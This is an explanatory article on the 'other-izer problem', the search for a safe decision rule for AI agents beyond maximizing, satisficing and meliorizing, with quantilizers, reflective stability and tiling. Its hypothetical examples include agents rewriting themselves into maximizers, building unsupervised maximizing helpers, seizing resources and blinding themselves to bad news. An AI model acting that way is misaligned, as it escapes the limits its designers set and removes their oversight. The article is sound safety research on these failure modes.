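# The other-izer problem: finding a safe rule for pursuing goals besides maximizing and satisficing

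## What the problem asks for

The other-izer problem is the open problem of finding a good rule for an artificial agent to use in turning its goals into choices. The familiar rules (maximizing, satisficing and meliorizing) all have serious defects, and an "other-izer" would follow a different rule that nobody has yet identified. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the safety of advanced AI, stated the problem in *Other-izing (wanted: new optimization idiom)*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital. He asks for a rule that an agent with limited computing power could use, that people would accept in a powerful AI, and that the AI would keep when it could rewrite itself or build other agents.

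### Utility, decision rules and bounded agents

Decision theorists represent what an agent wants by a utility function, which assigns a score to every possible outcome. An agent rarely knows which outcome an action will lead to, so it averages the scores, weighting each by its probability. The result is the action's expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o), summed over the possible outcomes o.

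Suppose an AI's job is to paint a car pink, and the utility is 1 if at least one car ends up pink and 0 otherwise. A plan with a 90% chance of success has an expected utility of 0.9.

Expected utilities rank an agent's plans, and its decision rule determines which one it carries out. A maximizer takes the available plan with the highest expected utility. A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a fixed threshold, say 0.95. A meliorizer replaces its current plan only with one that has higher expected utility. Agents with the same utility function can act quite differently if their decision rules differ.

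Standard theory assumes that agents maximize. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes the "economic man" of that theory as an agent with complete information about its options, perfect foresight of their consequences and the means to work out which option is best. Real agents are bounded, meaning they have too little computing power to evaluate everything they might do. Ten options at each of twenty steps make 10²⁰ different plans, and a machine that evaluated a billion plans a second would need about three thousand years to evaluate them all.

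### Successors and tiling

An advanced AI might be able to change its own program, including its decision rule. Making the change is a choice like any other. The agent has to judge whether to run a program that will act in certain ways. It would face much the same choice if it were installing that program in a second machine, so the word "successor" covers both an agent that another agent builds and the agent that results from a rewrite.

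Even a decision to keep thinking has this form. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of a chess player that can model itself. The player would not spend another minute thinking if it expected those thoughts to aim at losing the game, but it cannot predict them exactly. It has to judge its later self by general features of how that self will reason.

In *Tiling agents theory*, Yudkowsky compares agents that build successors very like themselves to repeating tiles on a plane. A LessWrong entry describes the difficulty as one of trust, because the original agent needs reason to believe that even distant successors will keep goals like its own. If all the agents reason by formal proof from the same axioms, the obvious way to justify that trust would be to prove that whatever the successors conclude is true. Löb's theorem, which limits what a formal system can prove about its own reliability,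 blocks the straightforward version of this approach. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

### Reflective consistency and reflective stability

Two conditions describe how a decision rule fares when an agent can choose its successors. Let S(R) be the set of decision rules that an agent following rule R would approve for them. Then:

- R is reflectively consistent if S(R) contains R.
- R is reflectively stable if S(R) contains R and contains no rule that drops R.

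A successor may differ in other ways, for instance by being faster or better informed.

The Alignment Forum's entry on reflective consistency illustrates the definitions. A satisficer will approve another satisficer, so its rule is consistent. The rule is not stable, because a satisficer may also approve a maximizer if it expects that building one would meet the threshold. An agent whose utility function counts only paperclips will ordinarily approve only successors that also want paperclips, so that goal is stable. A causal decision theorist, who chooses actions by what they will cause, is not even consistent.

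The standard example of that failure is Newcomb's problem. An agent can take a closed box alone or take it together with a second box that holds a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that the agent would leave the second box. The choice can't change what is already in the closed box, so a causal decision theorist takes both and almost always finds the closed one empty. If the same agent could modify itself before the prediction, it would make itself take only the closed box.

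Reflective consistency is easy to satisfy. An agent that approved every possible successor would have it, but that would give no assurance about what the successors would be like. Reflective stability is the more demanding condition, though Arbital's *Reflective stability* defines it only "in some regard". A satisficer that wants paperclips and turns itself into a maximizer that wants paperclips is stable in its goal but not in its rule for pursuing that goal, and the other-izer problem requires a stable rule.

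Stability also doesn't make a property good. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he objects now to the killings he would commit later. A paperclip maximizer refuses to give up paperclips for a similar reason. Designers can rely on a self-improving AI to fix its weak poker or its ignorance of general relativity, but not to fix a stable property that only they consider a fault. They would therefore have to get that property right beforehand. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in a comment that it is more promising to build a system that defers to human judgment on such matters and adopts whatever settings people would endorse on reflection. If that worked, the AI's initial decision rule would matter less.

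Not all writers use these terms the same way. Stuart Armstrong's *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* says that satisficers aren't even reflectively consistent, because in some situations a satisficer will prefer to become a maximizer. Under the definitions above, this counts only against their stability. The disagreement is about vocabulary, since Armstrong also regards becoming a maximizer as the general way "other-ising" designs fail.

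In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) use a more general notion of tiling, in which a set of properties tiles if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them over time. This is weaker than reflective stability, because it also covers an agent that is indifferent between keeping its rule and dropping it. They prove a tiling result for a version of updateless decision theory, under which an agent follows the policy it would have wanted to commit to in advance. They assume that every policy involving self-modification has an alternative that produces the same outward behaviour without it. If utility depends only on outward behaviour, the two policies have equal utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

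Demski and colleagues call that assumption fairness, and it excludes environments that punish an agent for staying as it is. The result also applies only to a maximizer that selects its entire policy in a single computation, which they say powerful agents cannot feasibly do. It therefore does not resolve the question for bounded agents.

### Where the problem came from

The first paper on tiling had already failed to solve the bounded case. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff circulated it as a draft in 2013. Most of it is about self-modifying agents that act on formal proofs, but it also covers agents that reason with probabilities and, in its closing section, bounded agents. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff end by admitting that they cannot name a suitable decision rule even at the most general level.

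Yudkowsky's post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), which announced the draft, summarizes the verdict: maximization is impossible, satisficing is too weak, and "Schmidhuber's swapping criterion is underspecified". That criterion is a form of meliorizing and comes from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself. The Arbital page later named this gap and listed requirements for filling it.

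Yudkowsky defends the use of idealized mathematics for a problem about limited agents with an example from chess. He argues that someone who cannot describe how to play perfectly with infinite computing power is confused about the game and has no hope of building a chess computer, even though that description is a long way from a working machine. One commenter on the post argued that so many unrelated models of future AI are possible that work on any one of them will probably prove irrelevant. Yudkowsky answered that a formal model with known faults at least lets people say exactly what is missing. The other-izer problem is a fair example of that benefit, whether or not the model resembles a real AI.

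### The requirements

A bounded agent must be able to use the rule. This excludes strict maximizing, as well as any rule that requires finding the best plan and then settling for a lesser one, because a bounded agent lacks the resources to find the best plan.

The rule must also lead to acceptable behaviour in what Yudkowsky calls a Task AGI, an artificial general intelligence that pursues limited, short-term goals its users give it. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) contrasts this with a "Sovereign", which plans for the long term and directs itself. An AI told to paint one car pink should not fill the galaxies with pink cars. Yudkowsky would also be disturbed to see an otherwise well-behaved AI give up a large amount of expected utility for no reason, as a satisficer's rule permits.

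Yudkowsky requires, at a minimum, that behaviour under self-modification be reflectively consistent. An agent whose rule lacks this property will discard the rule when it gets the chance, and its designers' conclusions about its behaviour will then no longer apply.

Reflective stability is preferable to reflective consistency because a consistent rule can still allow the agent to switch to a different one. Small risks also add up over many rewrites. If each rewrite carried an independent 1% chance of losing the rule, the rule would survive a hundred rewrites only about 37% of the time. In his 2013 post, Yudkowsky gives this as the reason for wanting something like proof, because testing each new version can leave a new chance of disaster each time, whereas a proof is as reliable as its axioms however often the agent relies on it.

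Arbital's *Mild optimization* adds a last item to the list, an adjustable strength set by a "mildness" parameter, which should itself be stable. Mild optimization means pursuing a goal only as hard as the goal needs. For example, an AI with the goal of painting a car paints it and stops, without trying to improve the twentieth decimal place of its score. Other suggested names include "soft optimization" and "optimehzation".

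Mildness is desirable because powerful optimization makes flaws in a system more dangerous. A slightly wrong goal or an imperfect safeguard may do no harm while the agent considers ordinary plans, but fail badly once it searches through extreme ones. Limiting the goal does not by itself solve this, because an agent that wants at least one pink car to exist can keep working indefinitely to raise the probability that one does.

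### Why delegated optimization has to count

Yudkowsky locates the main difficulty of mild optimization in reflective stability, which matters for more than AIs that edit their own code. A decision rule governs how an agent selects a plan, but the plan may itself contain a process that does more selecting. Building a powerful maximizer and handing it the job might take the first agent very little effort, so the plan would count as mild if measured only by that agent's own effort. A sufficiently clever and lazy person might likewise build an AI because that was easier than doing the work. Since the maximizer would still optimize the world at full strength, Arbital's account counts the second agent's optimization as the first agent's own.

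The same goes for what Yudkowsky calls daemons, optimizing processes that arise inside the agent's computations or in its environment. If an agent deliberately creates a daemon, the daemon's optimizing power should count, even when creating it is easy. Delegation can still be permissible. If θ stands for the degree of mildness, building another θ-mild agent could count as a θ-mild solution.

Drawing the boundary is hard because optimization comes in small pieces. A thermostat forces one part of the world to a particular temperature, and an agent could assemble a great deal of optimization from devices that are far from being agents. In the agent's own reasoning, a step that picks the top-ranked option is as easy to write as one that picks at random among the high-ranked options. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* mentions designs whose algorithms stay mostly known and fixed, which makes the danger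 smaller. But Yudkowsky says such a design can be relied on without a stable rule only if the agent sets up no process, in its environment or in its plans, more complicated than a pocket calculator.

Counting delegated optimization also requires a way to measure it, which the Arbital article does not provide. Yudkowsky thought the phenomenon would be hard to demonstrate in the machine learning systems of the time or to capture faithfully in a toy problem, and he expected most progress to come from idealized analysis. He was interested in the quantilizer, which picks at random from the better ordinary actions, because its rule does not make building a more powerful optimizer just as acceptable as acting directly.

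### Mild optimization and low impact

Mild optimization is different from low impact, another property that researchers want in an AI that performs limited tasks. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor et al., 2016) lists impact measures and mild optimization as separate research topics. A low-impact agent changes little in the world apart from its task. It may still not be mild, because mildness concerns how hard an agent tries, and an agent can try extremely hard to have a low impact.

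An AI might be asked to paint one car pink while keeping its side effects, by some numerical measure, as small as possible. If it maximizes, it will search through stranger and stranger plans to lower the measure by another decimal place. If the measure has even a subtle flaw, this is the kind of search that would find it, and the AI might choose a plan that scores close to zero but does something terrible that the measure misses. A mild optimizer would get the side effects fairly low and then stop, so the flaw might never matter.

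Mildness alone is not enough either. An agent that was hardly trying could still find an easy plan that ended with galaxies full of pink cars, and its mildness would not make it prefer a plan with fewer side effects. Yudkowsky therefore wants to combine both properties with a small, clearly achievable goal. He wants designers to make each safeguard as sound as they can, with the others as backup in case it fails.

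## Maximizing, satisficing and meliorizing, and why each falls short

### Maximizing

To know that a plan is the best one available, an agent needs an upper limit on the expected utility of everything else it could do, and a bounded agent has never considered most of those options. In a small problem, such as choosing the shortest of a few routes, a proof can supply this limit, but there is no known way to get one for an AI acting in the world at large.

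Having the agent weigh computing time against the gain from more searching doesn't solve this problem. The agent would stop when another minute of thought was no longer worth the time, but it has to estimate the gain before doing the thinking, and it can't find the best estimate for the same reason that it couldn't find the best plan. Whatever method it uses to decide when to stop becomes part of its real decision rule, and the word "maximizer" doesn't specify that method.

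Maximizing also makes it hard for an agent to justify building a successor. In their 2013 draft on tiling, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff require that an agent be able to trust a successor without predicting its choices. Demski and colleagues call this the Vingean principle. A maximizer may build a successor only if doing so has at least as high an expected utility as every alternative, so it would have to compare choices it can't foresee with options it can't list. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found no version of maximizing with which bounded agents could tile.

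It might seem enough to come close to maximizing. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2016 that the option of self-modification does no harm to a perfect maximizer that judges the future by its current utility function. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that this result fails for an agent whose choices each fall short of the best by up to a small amount ε. Their agent can gain between 0 and 1 at each step, and it discounts the future by a factor γ per step. After t steps of possible self-modification, the most it can have lost is:

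min( ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ) )

The second term is the most value the agent can lose. The first term grows exponentially with t because of discounting. Harm that begins at step t counts for only γ^(t−1) as much today, so a rewrite that will ruin the agent later can look like a tiny mistake now. If γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.01, the possible loss starts at a thousandth of the attainable value and reaches all of it by step 67.

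This is a worst case, which assumes that the agent can rewrite itself without limit and that no human corrects it. Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent would perform this badly. They also find that agents that optimize perfectly, but with slightly wrong beliefs or a slightly wrong utility function, do not deteriorate over time. The deterioration comes from choosing imperfectly, which a bounded agent can't avoid.

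### A tiling result for maximizers

Demski and colleagues have a tiling result for an agent that selects its whole policy at once, but the hard part is trusting a later decision, which such an agent never has to do. They therefore also study UDT 1.0, an older version of updateless decision theory in which the agent chooses one response at a time.

This kind of agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks it to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that it is now in the second round and asks again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. Pressing green both times is best, but an agent that expects to press red in the other round will press red in this one too. It would then have a reason to rewrite itself.

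One of the theorems simply assumes such problems away. Demski and colleagues are dissatisfied with it, because the agent then trusts itself only on the strength of an assumption that its decisions are good. In their most developed theorem the agent has to reason about its own decision rule. They assume that:

- each self-modification fixes exactly one other response and can't force further self-modifications;
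- fixing a response by self-modification is worth exactly as much as making the same response without it;
- the agent knows that all its choices will follow UDT 1.0, though not what they will be;
- the response that looks best by itself also belongs to the best pair of responses;
- the agent expects at least the full value of the best pair when it knows only that its other response will be the one that belongs to that pair.

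The proof is that modifying itself amounts to fixing one other response, and no fixed response can beat the best pair. The agent already expects to make the response in that pair, so it gains nothing by modifying itself.

The last assumption, which Demski and colleagues call "Faith in Joint Argmax", is the weakest point. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and they admit that this comes close to violating the Vingean principle. They also call the limits on self-modification severe and present the theorems only as sketches.

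An unsigned follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes the assumption for an agent that learns. If the agent misjudges the value of the best pair by some amount, its preference for modifying itself can exceed zero by at most that amount. With enough exploration, or with some restrictions on the environment, the average error shrinks towards zero. This is weak protection, because one disastrous rewrite early on would barely affect an average over an unlimited run. The follow-up also keeps the rule that a self-modification can fix only a single response.

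### Capped utility and satisficing

A maximizer would be unacceptable even if it tiled. For the AI that has to paint one car pink, a second pink car adds nothing to the score, but the AI can never be completely certain that the first car is pink, and a plan with a 0.9999 probability of success still beats one with a probability of 0.999. So it might paint spare cars, guard them and keep checking the colour. According to Arbital, if there is always a slightly better plan that takes one more erg (a tiny unit of energy), a maximizer will use all the energy it can reach.

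This agent is a maximizer with a utility function capped at 1, though people sometimes call it a satisficer because of the cap. A satisficer's threshold applies to expected utility. If the threshold is 0.95, a satisficer may carry out a plan with an expected utility of 0.96 without looking for a better one.

The two designs can behave very differently. A commenter on Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) imagines a gamble with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips. If utility is the number of paperclips, the gamble has an expected utility of 10. A satisficer with a threshold of 9 may take it, although it will almost certainly end up with nothing. If utility instead stops rising at nine paperclips, the gamble's expected utility is practically zero, so a maximizer will make the nine paperclips.

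A satisficing threshold permits mild plans without requiring them. If the threshold is a 0.95 probability of producing a pink car, a plan with a 0.99999999 probability also meets it, however extreme its measures.

The rule also permits a great deal of waste. In an example from the 2013 draft, the threshold is 2×10¹⁵, and the agent considers a lottery with a 30% chance of a plan worth 10¹⁶, a 60% chance of 0 and a 10% chance of −10¹⁶. The expected utility is:

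0.3 × 10¹⁶ + 0.6 × 0 − 0.1 × 10¹⁶ = 2 × 10¹⁵

This just meets the threshold, so the agent may accept the lottery even if it could carry out the good plan for certain. It would then give up four-fifths of the available value and accept a one-in-ten chance of an outcome as bad as the good plan is good. A higher threshold would reduce the waste but rule out more of the mild plans, and if it were too high, the agent might find no acceptable plan. To set the threshold well, designers would need to know, before the agent had looked for plans, roughly what it could achieve.

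### Whether satisficers want to become maximizers

A satisficer's low standards also apply to its own replacement. Armstrong argues that a satisficer capable of improving itself has a very easy way to reach its threshold, which is to turn itself into a maximizer. The argument has four steps:

1. A satisficer accepts any action whose expected utility reaches the threshold.
2. A maximizer with the same utility function always takes the option with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes takes a lower one. The presence of a maximizer therefore gives at least as much expected utility as the presence of a satisficer, unless other agents punish maximizers.
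3. If the satisficer has a strategy that meets the threshold, a maximizer could carry out that strategy or a better one. Becoming a maximizer meets the threshold too.
4. The strategy may be complicated, while a self-improving agent can rewrite itself easily. Becoming a maximizer is then the easier way to succeed.

Armstrong concludes that satisficers are probably as dangerous as maximizers unless their designers manage to ban every variant of this move.

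The first three steps show only that a satisficer *may* become a maximizer. The claim that it wants to depends on the last step, and nothing in the satisficing rule makes an agent prefer what is easy. As one commenter noted, the rule doesn't determine which of two acceptable options a satisficer chooses. The argument also has a gap for bounded agents, which can't become perfect maximizers and would have to judge whether a stronger but still fallible optimizer would do well enough. Still, a rule that permits the switch is a serious problem for a designer, because it offers no assurance that the agent won't make it.

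Another commenter described a case in which a satisficer has to switch. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of nine paperclips, is on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she turns those down she gets ten. Sally knows that as a satisficer she would accept the nine, so her expected utility is:

½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5

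A maximizer would hold out for ten:

½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9

Only the maximizer reaches the threshold, so Sally rewrites herself as one before the toss. She would do the same even if she chose at random between nine and ten instead of always taking the first acceptable offer, because her expected utility would be only 8.75, still below the threshold.

The argument depends on the satisficer applying the threshold afresh at each decision. A satisficer that chose a complete strategy before the toss could plan to refuse the nine paperclips without rewriting itself. Armstrong took this to mean that such an agent would often behave like a maximizer already. A commenter replied that it would still be closer to a satisficer, because when several strategies passed the threshold, it could still choose among them.

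One objection is that the whole argument depends on how a satisficer is defined. If being satisfied is part of the utility function, so that nine paperclips are worth as much as ten, the agent has no reason to turn itself into one that insists on ten. Armstrong answered that this agent is a maximizer with a bounded utility function. The two sides ended up agreeing about how both designs behave and disagreeing only about which one should be called a satisficer.

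A stronger objection is that a satisfied agent has no motive to change. If Sally already expected to get nine paperclips, she could stay as she was. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximizer would meet the requirement, while staying a satisficer might not. That is right when the agent still has to act to reach its threshold, but it again shows only that the change is acceptable, not that the agent will prefer it. Requiring the agent to keep its expected utility above the threshold forever doesn't help much either. One participant pointed out that an agent could do this by blinding itself or switching itself off once it reached the threshold, since no bad news could then lower its estimate.

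A third commenter thought the real danger was that a satisficer may build a maximizer, rather than that it may want to become one. A simple way to reach many goals is to make a helper that gathers as many resources as it can. The satisficer may then stop once it is satisfied, while the helper carries on unsupervised. This seems the most worrying version of the problem, because a satisficer with no preference for maximizing could still build a maximizing helper if it found that option good enough.

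Sally's case also bears on whether satisficing is reflectively consistent. Arbital holds that it is, but Armstrong disagrees in *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers*. Sally can't approve of keeping her rule, because staying a satisficer leaves her below her threshold. Armstrong considers one such situation enough to make the rule inconsistent, while Arbital requires only that a satisficer be able to approve of a similar satisficer in suitable situations.

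### Meliorizing and the Gödel machine

A meliorizer compares each new plan with its current one, so it needs no fixed threshold. The best-known design of this kind is the Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber proposed in *Gödel Machines* (2003) and described again in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (2009).

A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a second program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its own code, its environment and its utility function. It searches for a new program and a proof that switching to it now has higher utility than keeping the current code. When it finds both, it switches. The new program can replace any part of the old software, including the proof searcher.

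Schmidhuber argues that the machine would not greedily take the first small improvement it found. If it keeps its current code, it will go on searching, so the value of keeping that code already includes any better rewrite it would find later. A proof that switching is better therefore shows that waiting is not worthwhile, if the axioms are consistent.

That answers the charge of greed, but it requires the machine to put an upper limit on what its own future searching would achieve, which is a smaller version of the maximizer's problem. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes another obstacle, which is that the machine can't prove that its proof system is consistent. An inconsistent system can prove anything, so if the machine left its code alone, it might later approve the best possible policy by a lucky mistake.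 Since the machine can't rule this out, it can't prove that any given rewrite is strictly better than waiting.

Schmidhuber also allows a relaxed version, in which the machine may switch once it has proved that switching will not make things worse. The machine can then accept changes that bring no benefit, which is a concern if one of them removes the decision rule.

Yudkowsky's complaint that the swapping rule is underspecified has some force, because the rule's results depend heavily on what a new plan has to beat. Suppose an asteroid is going to destroy Earth and an AI's current plan is to do nothing. If a new plan only has to beat doing nothing, a plan with a 1% chance of deflecting the asteroid passes. The AI might use its only rocket on that plan when another hour of searching would have produced one with a 90% chance. If the new plan has to beat whatever the AI would otherwise find,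 the AI must work out what its search will find before it has searched.

Meliorizing doesn't give mild behaviour either. An AI whose current plan has a 99.9% chance of producing a pink car will switch to one with a 99.99% chance if it finds one. The rule has no stopping point, so the longer the AI searches, the more it behaves like a maximizer.

### How a meliorizer can approve another meliorizer

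The main positive result about meliorizers, from *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014), concerns a simpler agent with a fallback policy, a suggester and a verifier. The suggester, which the agent need not trust, proposes an action along with a proof that the action has at least as much expected utility as the fallback. If the verifier finds the proof valid, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, it follows the fallback.

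One possible action is to build a successor. Soares shows that the parent can approve a successor with the same utility function if it can prove that:

- the successor will either follow its own fallback or take an action that its verifier's proof system can prove to be at least as good;
- whatever that proof system can prove is true;
- building the successor would be at least as good as the parent's own fallback even if the successor only ever followed its fallback, allowing for the chance that the attempt to build it fails.

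Because the successor's proofs are reliable, its actions do at least as well as its own fallback would. By the last condition, that fallback is at least as good as the parent's, so the parent has the proof it needs. Soares gives Botworld, a simulated grid of programmable robots, as an example of an environment where an agent could establish these conditions. The result adapts an earlier proof by Fallenstein and Soares.

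The Löbian obstacle arises when the parent tries to prove that the successor's proof system is reliable. If both use the same system, the parent has to prove, among other things, that if the system proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. That amounts to proving that the system is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency. More generally, by Löb's theorem, the system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" only for statements it can already prove. So the parent would first have to prove the conclusions it wants to leave to its successor.

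The simplest way around this is to give each successor a weaker proof system than its parent's. Fallenstein and Soares note that an agent starting at level seven of such a hierarchy could rewrite itself only seven times. A more promising construction by Fallenstein uses an infinite series of systems, each able to trust the next on a restricted class of statements, such as the statement that the AI will not have destroyed the world by any given time. An agent using this construction could justify any number of rewrites.

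Too much trust causes a different failure, which Fallenstein and Soares call the procrastination paradox. An agent wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. It reasons that if it does nothing now, its next self will either press the button or have proof that someone will press it later, so it can safely wait. Every later self reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. An agent that can't prove its successor's reliability can't justify waiting, so it presses the button. Any solution to the Löbian obstacle must therefore not reintroduce this paradox.

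Reasoning with probabilities may help. Demski and colleagues studied expected utility maximizers partly because Armstrong had observed that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. But Fallenstein and Soares report that one probabilistic system, designed by Paul Christiano and others to avoid the obstacle, suffers from the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

Even if these problems were fully solved, Soares's proof would show only that meliorizing is consistent, meaning that a meliorizer can approve a similar successor. It would not show that meliorizing is stable, because a meliorizer could also approve a different kind of successor. The parent only has to prove that building the successor is at least as good as following the fallback, and a successor that optimized much harder could pass that test. Arbital gives this as a reason to doubt that meliorizing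 is stable. If becoming a maximizer has higher expected utility than remaining a meliorizer, the agent's own rule favors switching.

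## Quantilizing, or choosing at random from the better ordinary actions

Satisficers and meliorizers may build a maximizer because their rules don't limit how likely they are to do so. In a 2016 workshop paper, Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a rule with such a limit. An agent that follows it is called a quantilizer.

### How a quantilizer chooses

A quantilizer needs a base distribution, which gives each action a probability, such as the probability that a person would take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution and draws one action at random from that part. For example, a 0.1-quantilizer draws from the top 10%.

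Let B(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. Then:

- Q(a) = B(a) / q if the action lies wholly within the top fraction;
- Q(a) = 0 if it lies wholly outside;
- an action that straddles the cut-off gets whatever probability is left.

Suppose an AI that has to paint a car pink has five plans:

| Plan | Expected utility | Base probability | Probability under a 0.1-quantilizer |
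|---|---|---|---|
| Seize a paint factory | 0.9999 | 0.1% | 1% |
| Pay a body shop | 0.97 | 4% | 40% |
| Spray the car carefully | 0.95 | 6% | 59% |
| Spray the car in a hurry | 0.80 | 50% | 0% |
| Use leftover house paint | 0.50 | 39.9% | 0% |

A maximizer would seize the factory, whereas the quantilizer has a 99% chance of doing something sensible. The quantilizer's expected utility is about 0.96, compared with 0.70 for the base distribution.

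The fraction q controls how mildly the agent optimizes. At q = 1, the agent copies the base distribution. As q approaches 0, the agent becomes a maximizer that considers only actions with nonzero base probability. If q is too large, the agent often takes mediocre actions, and if q is too small, it chooses only from extreme ones.

A bounded agent can approximate the rule by sampling. With q = 0.01, it could draw a thousand actions from the base distribution, evaluate them and pick at random from the best ten. It doesn't need to know the best possible action. Sampling becomes impractical when q is as small as one in a billion, because the agent would have to search for good actions instead of waiting to draw them.

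### The limit on hidden costs

MIRI's announcement of the design, *New paper*, gives the example of an AI that is told to make money on the stock market and takes no account of whether it causes a crash. The crash is a hidden cost, a harm that the utility function leaves out. Taylor's main result limits hidden costs even if nobody can identify them.

Let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a, which can be zero but not negative. No action is more than 1/q times as likely under the quantilizer as under the base distribution, so:

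Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ B(a) · c(a)

A 0.1-quantilizer's expected hidden cost is therefore at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most 100 times.

Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same guarantee achieves more expected utility. The proof has two steps:

1. Suppose a rule makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does. If that action happened to carry all the hidden cost, the rule's expected cost would break the limit. A rule that respects the limit for every possible cost function must therefore keep each action's probability at or below B(a)/q.
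2. Given those caps, the way to get the most expected utility is to give the best action as much probability as its cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. The result is a quantilizer.

This guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. If the base distribution has an expected hidden cost of k, the quantilizer's true expected value could be as low as its expected utility minus k/q. In the car example, copying the base distribution guarantees 0.70 − k, while the 0.1-quantilizer guarantees 0.96 − 10k, so quantilizing has the better guarantee only if k is below about 0.03. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* similarly suggests choosing q from a bound on how far the agent's stated goal can be trusted.

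### Whether a quantilizer would build a maximizer

Armstrong argued against satisficers on the grounds that becoming a maximizer is an easy way to reach a threshold. MIRI replies that maximizing may be a good way to satisfice but not a good way to quantilize. If handing the job to a maximizer is very unlikely under the base distribution, the quantilizer will rarely do it, however much expected utility it would bring.

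How much protection this gives depends on the numbers. Suppose "build a maximizer" has a base probability of one in a million and q is 0.01. The chance that the quantilizer builds one is at most:

0.000001 / 0.01 = 0.0001

That is one in 10,000 for a single choice. Over 10,000 independent choices, the chance that it happens at least once could reach:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 63%

To keep the risk below 1% over the same run, the base probability would have to be about one in a hundred million per choice. If "build a maximizer" has a base probability of 0.01 and ranks highest, it fills the entire top 1%, so the quantilizer is certain to choose it.

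The rule also doesn't favor successors that quantilize. It caps the probability of every unusual action in the same way, including building another quantilizer. If the base distribution gives equal probability to building a quantilizer and building a maximizer, the maximizer will usually rank higher because it achieves more expected utility. Quantilizing is therefore not reflectively stable in general, and it isn't even consistent if the base distribution gives zero probability to building quantilizers.

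A quantilizer would weaken the guarantee even by building another quantilizer. If both are 0.01-quantilizers, each can make its own choice up to 100 times as likely, so a particular combination of the two choices can become up to 10,000 times as likely.

According to *infrafunctions and robust optimization*, any agent that judges its own random choices by an ordinary utility function has an incentive to stop randomizing, since a random mixture is optimal only if every action in it is optimal. In the car example, a 0.1-quantilizer that dropped its rule would raise its expected utility from 0.96 to 0.9999. A quantilizer ranks plans that would achieve such gains higher, though it doesn't always choose them.

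### An argument that quantilizers are stable

A commenter on the same post argued that an ordinary quantilizer is stable if the average error of its utility function over the base distribution is small. The simplest case is an agent that chooses a complete policy once, at the start. If a policy looks excellent to the agent but builds an optimizer that does great harm, the utility function is badly wrong about that policy. When the average error is small, such policies must have low base probability, and the quantilizer can multiply that probability by at most 1/q. The commenter said the same reasoning applies to an agent that chooses one action at a time, if it draws each action from the quantilizer's distribution given the actions it has already taken.

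The argument can be put in numbers. If the average error is at most ε, policies with an error of at least d have a combined base probability of at most ε/d. The quantilizer's chance of picking one of them is then at most:

ε / (d · q)

With ε = 0.0001, d = 0.5 and q = 0.01, this comes to 2%.

The argument seems correct, but most of the difficulty is in the assumption about average error. The same commenter thought that a simple base distribution over policies would not clearly separate those that create optimizers from those that don't, and that policies that create optimizers would therefore make up most of the top fraction. Another participant pointed out that a base distribution could consist entirely of policies that remove the quantilizing rule.

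The conclusion is also weaker than reflective stability, because it only limits the chance of a successor that does badly by the true goal. It doesn't rule out a successor that drops the rule and happens to do well.

### Repeated choice

The limit on hidden harm applies to one choice, and it can fail badly when an agent quantilizes many times. In Taylor's example, the agent plays two games. In each, it names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that much utility, and the base distribution makes all numbers equally likely.

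A 0.125-quantilizer that plays the games separately picks both numbers from between 0.875 and 1. The base distribution picks such a pair once in 64 tries on average. If all the hidden cost lies in those pairs, the agent's expected cost is 64 times that of the base distribution. If the agent instead quantilizes over pairs, it picks at random among all pairs that add up to at least 1.5, and its expected cost is 8 times that of the base distribution. In general, n separate choices can multiply the expected cost by as much as (1/q)ⁿ, while a single choice of the whole sequence multiplies it by at most 1/q.

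A drawback of choosing the whole sequence at once is that a long plan will hardly differ from ordinary behaviour in most of its steps. With q = 0.01 and a thousand steps, the complete plan can be at most 100 times as likely as under the base distribution, which averages out to making each step no more than about 0.5% likelier.

It also doesn't help with the earlier example. If an agent sampling from the base distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of building a maximizer at each of 10,000 steps, it will build one in about 1% of runs. A 0.01-quantilizer that selects an entire run can multiply this probability by 100, so in the worst case it is almost certain to build a maximizer. Designers would need a base distribution under which the agent is very unlikely to build a maximizer over its whole lifetime.

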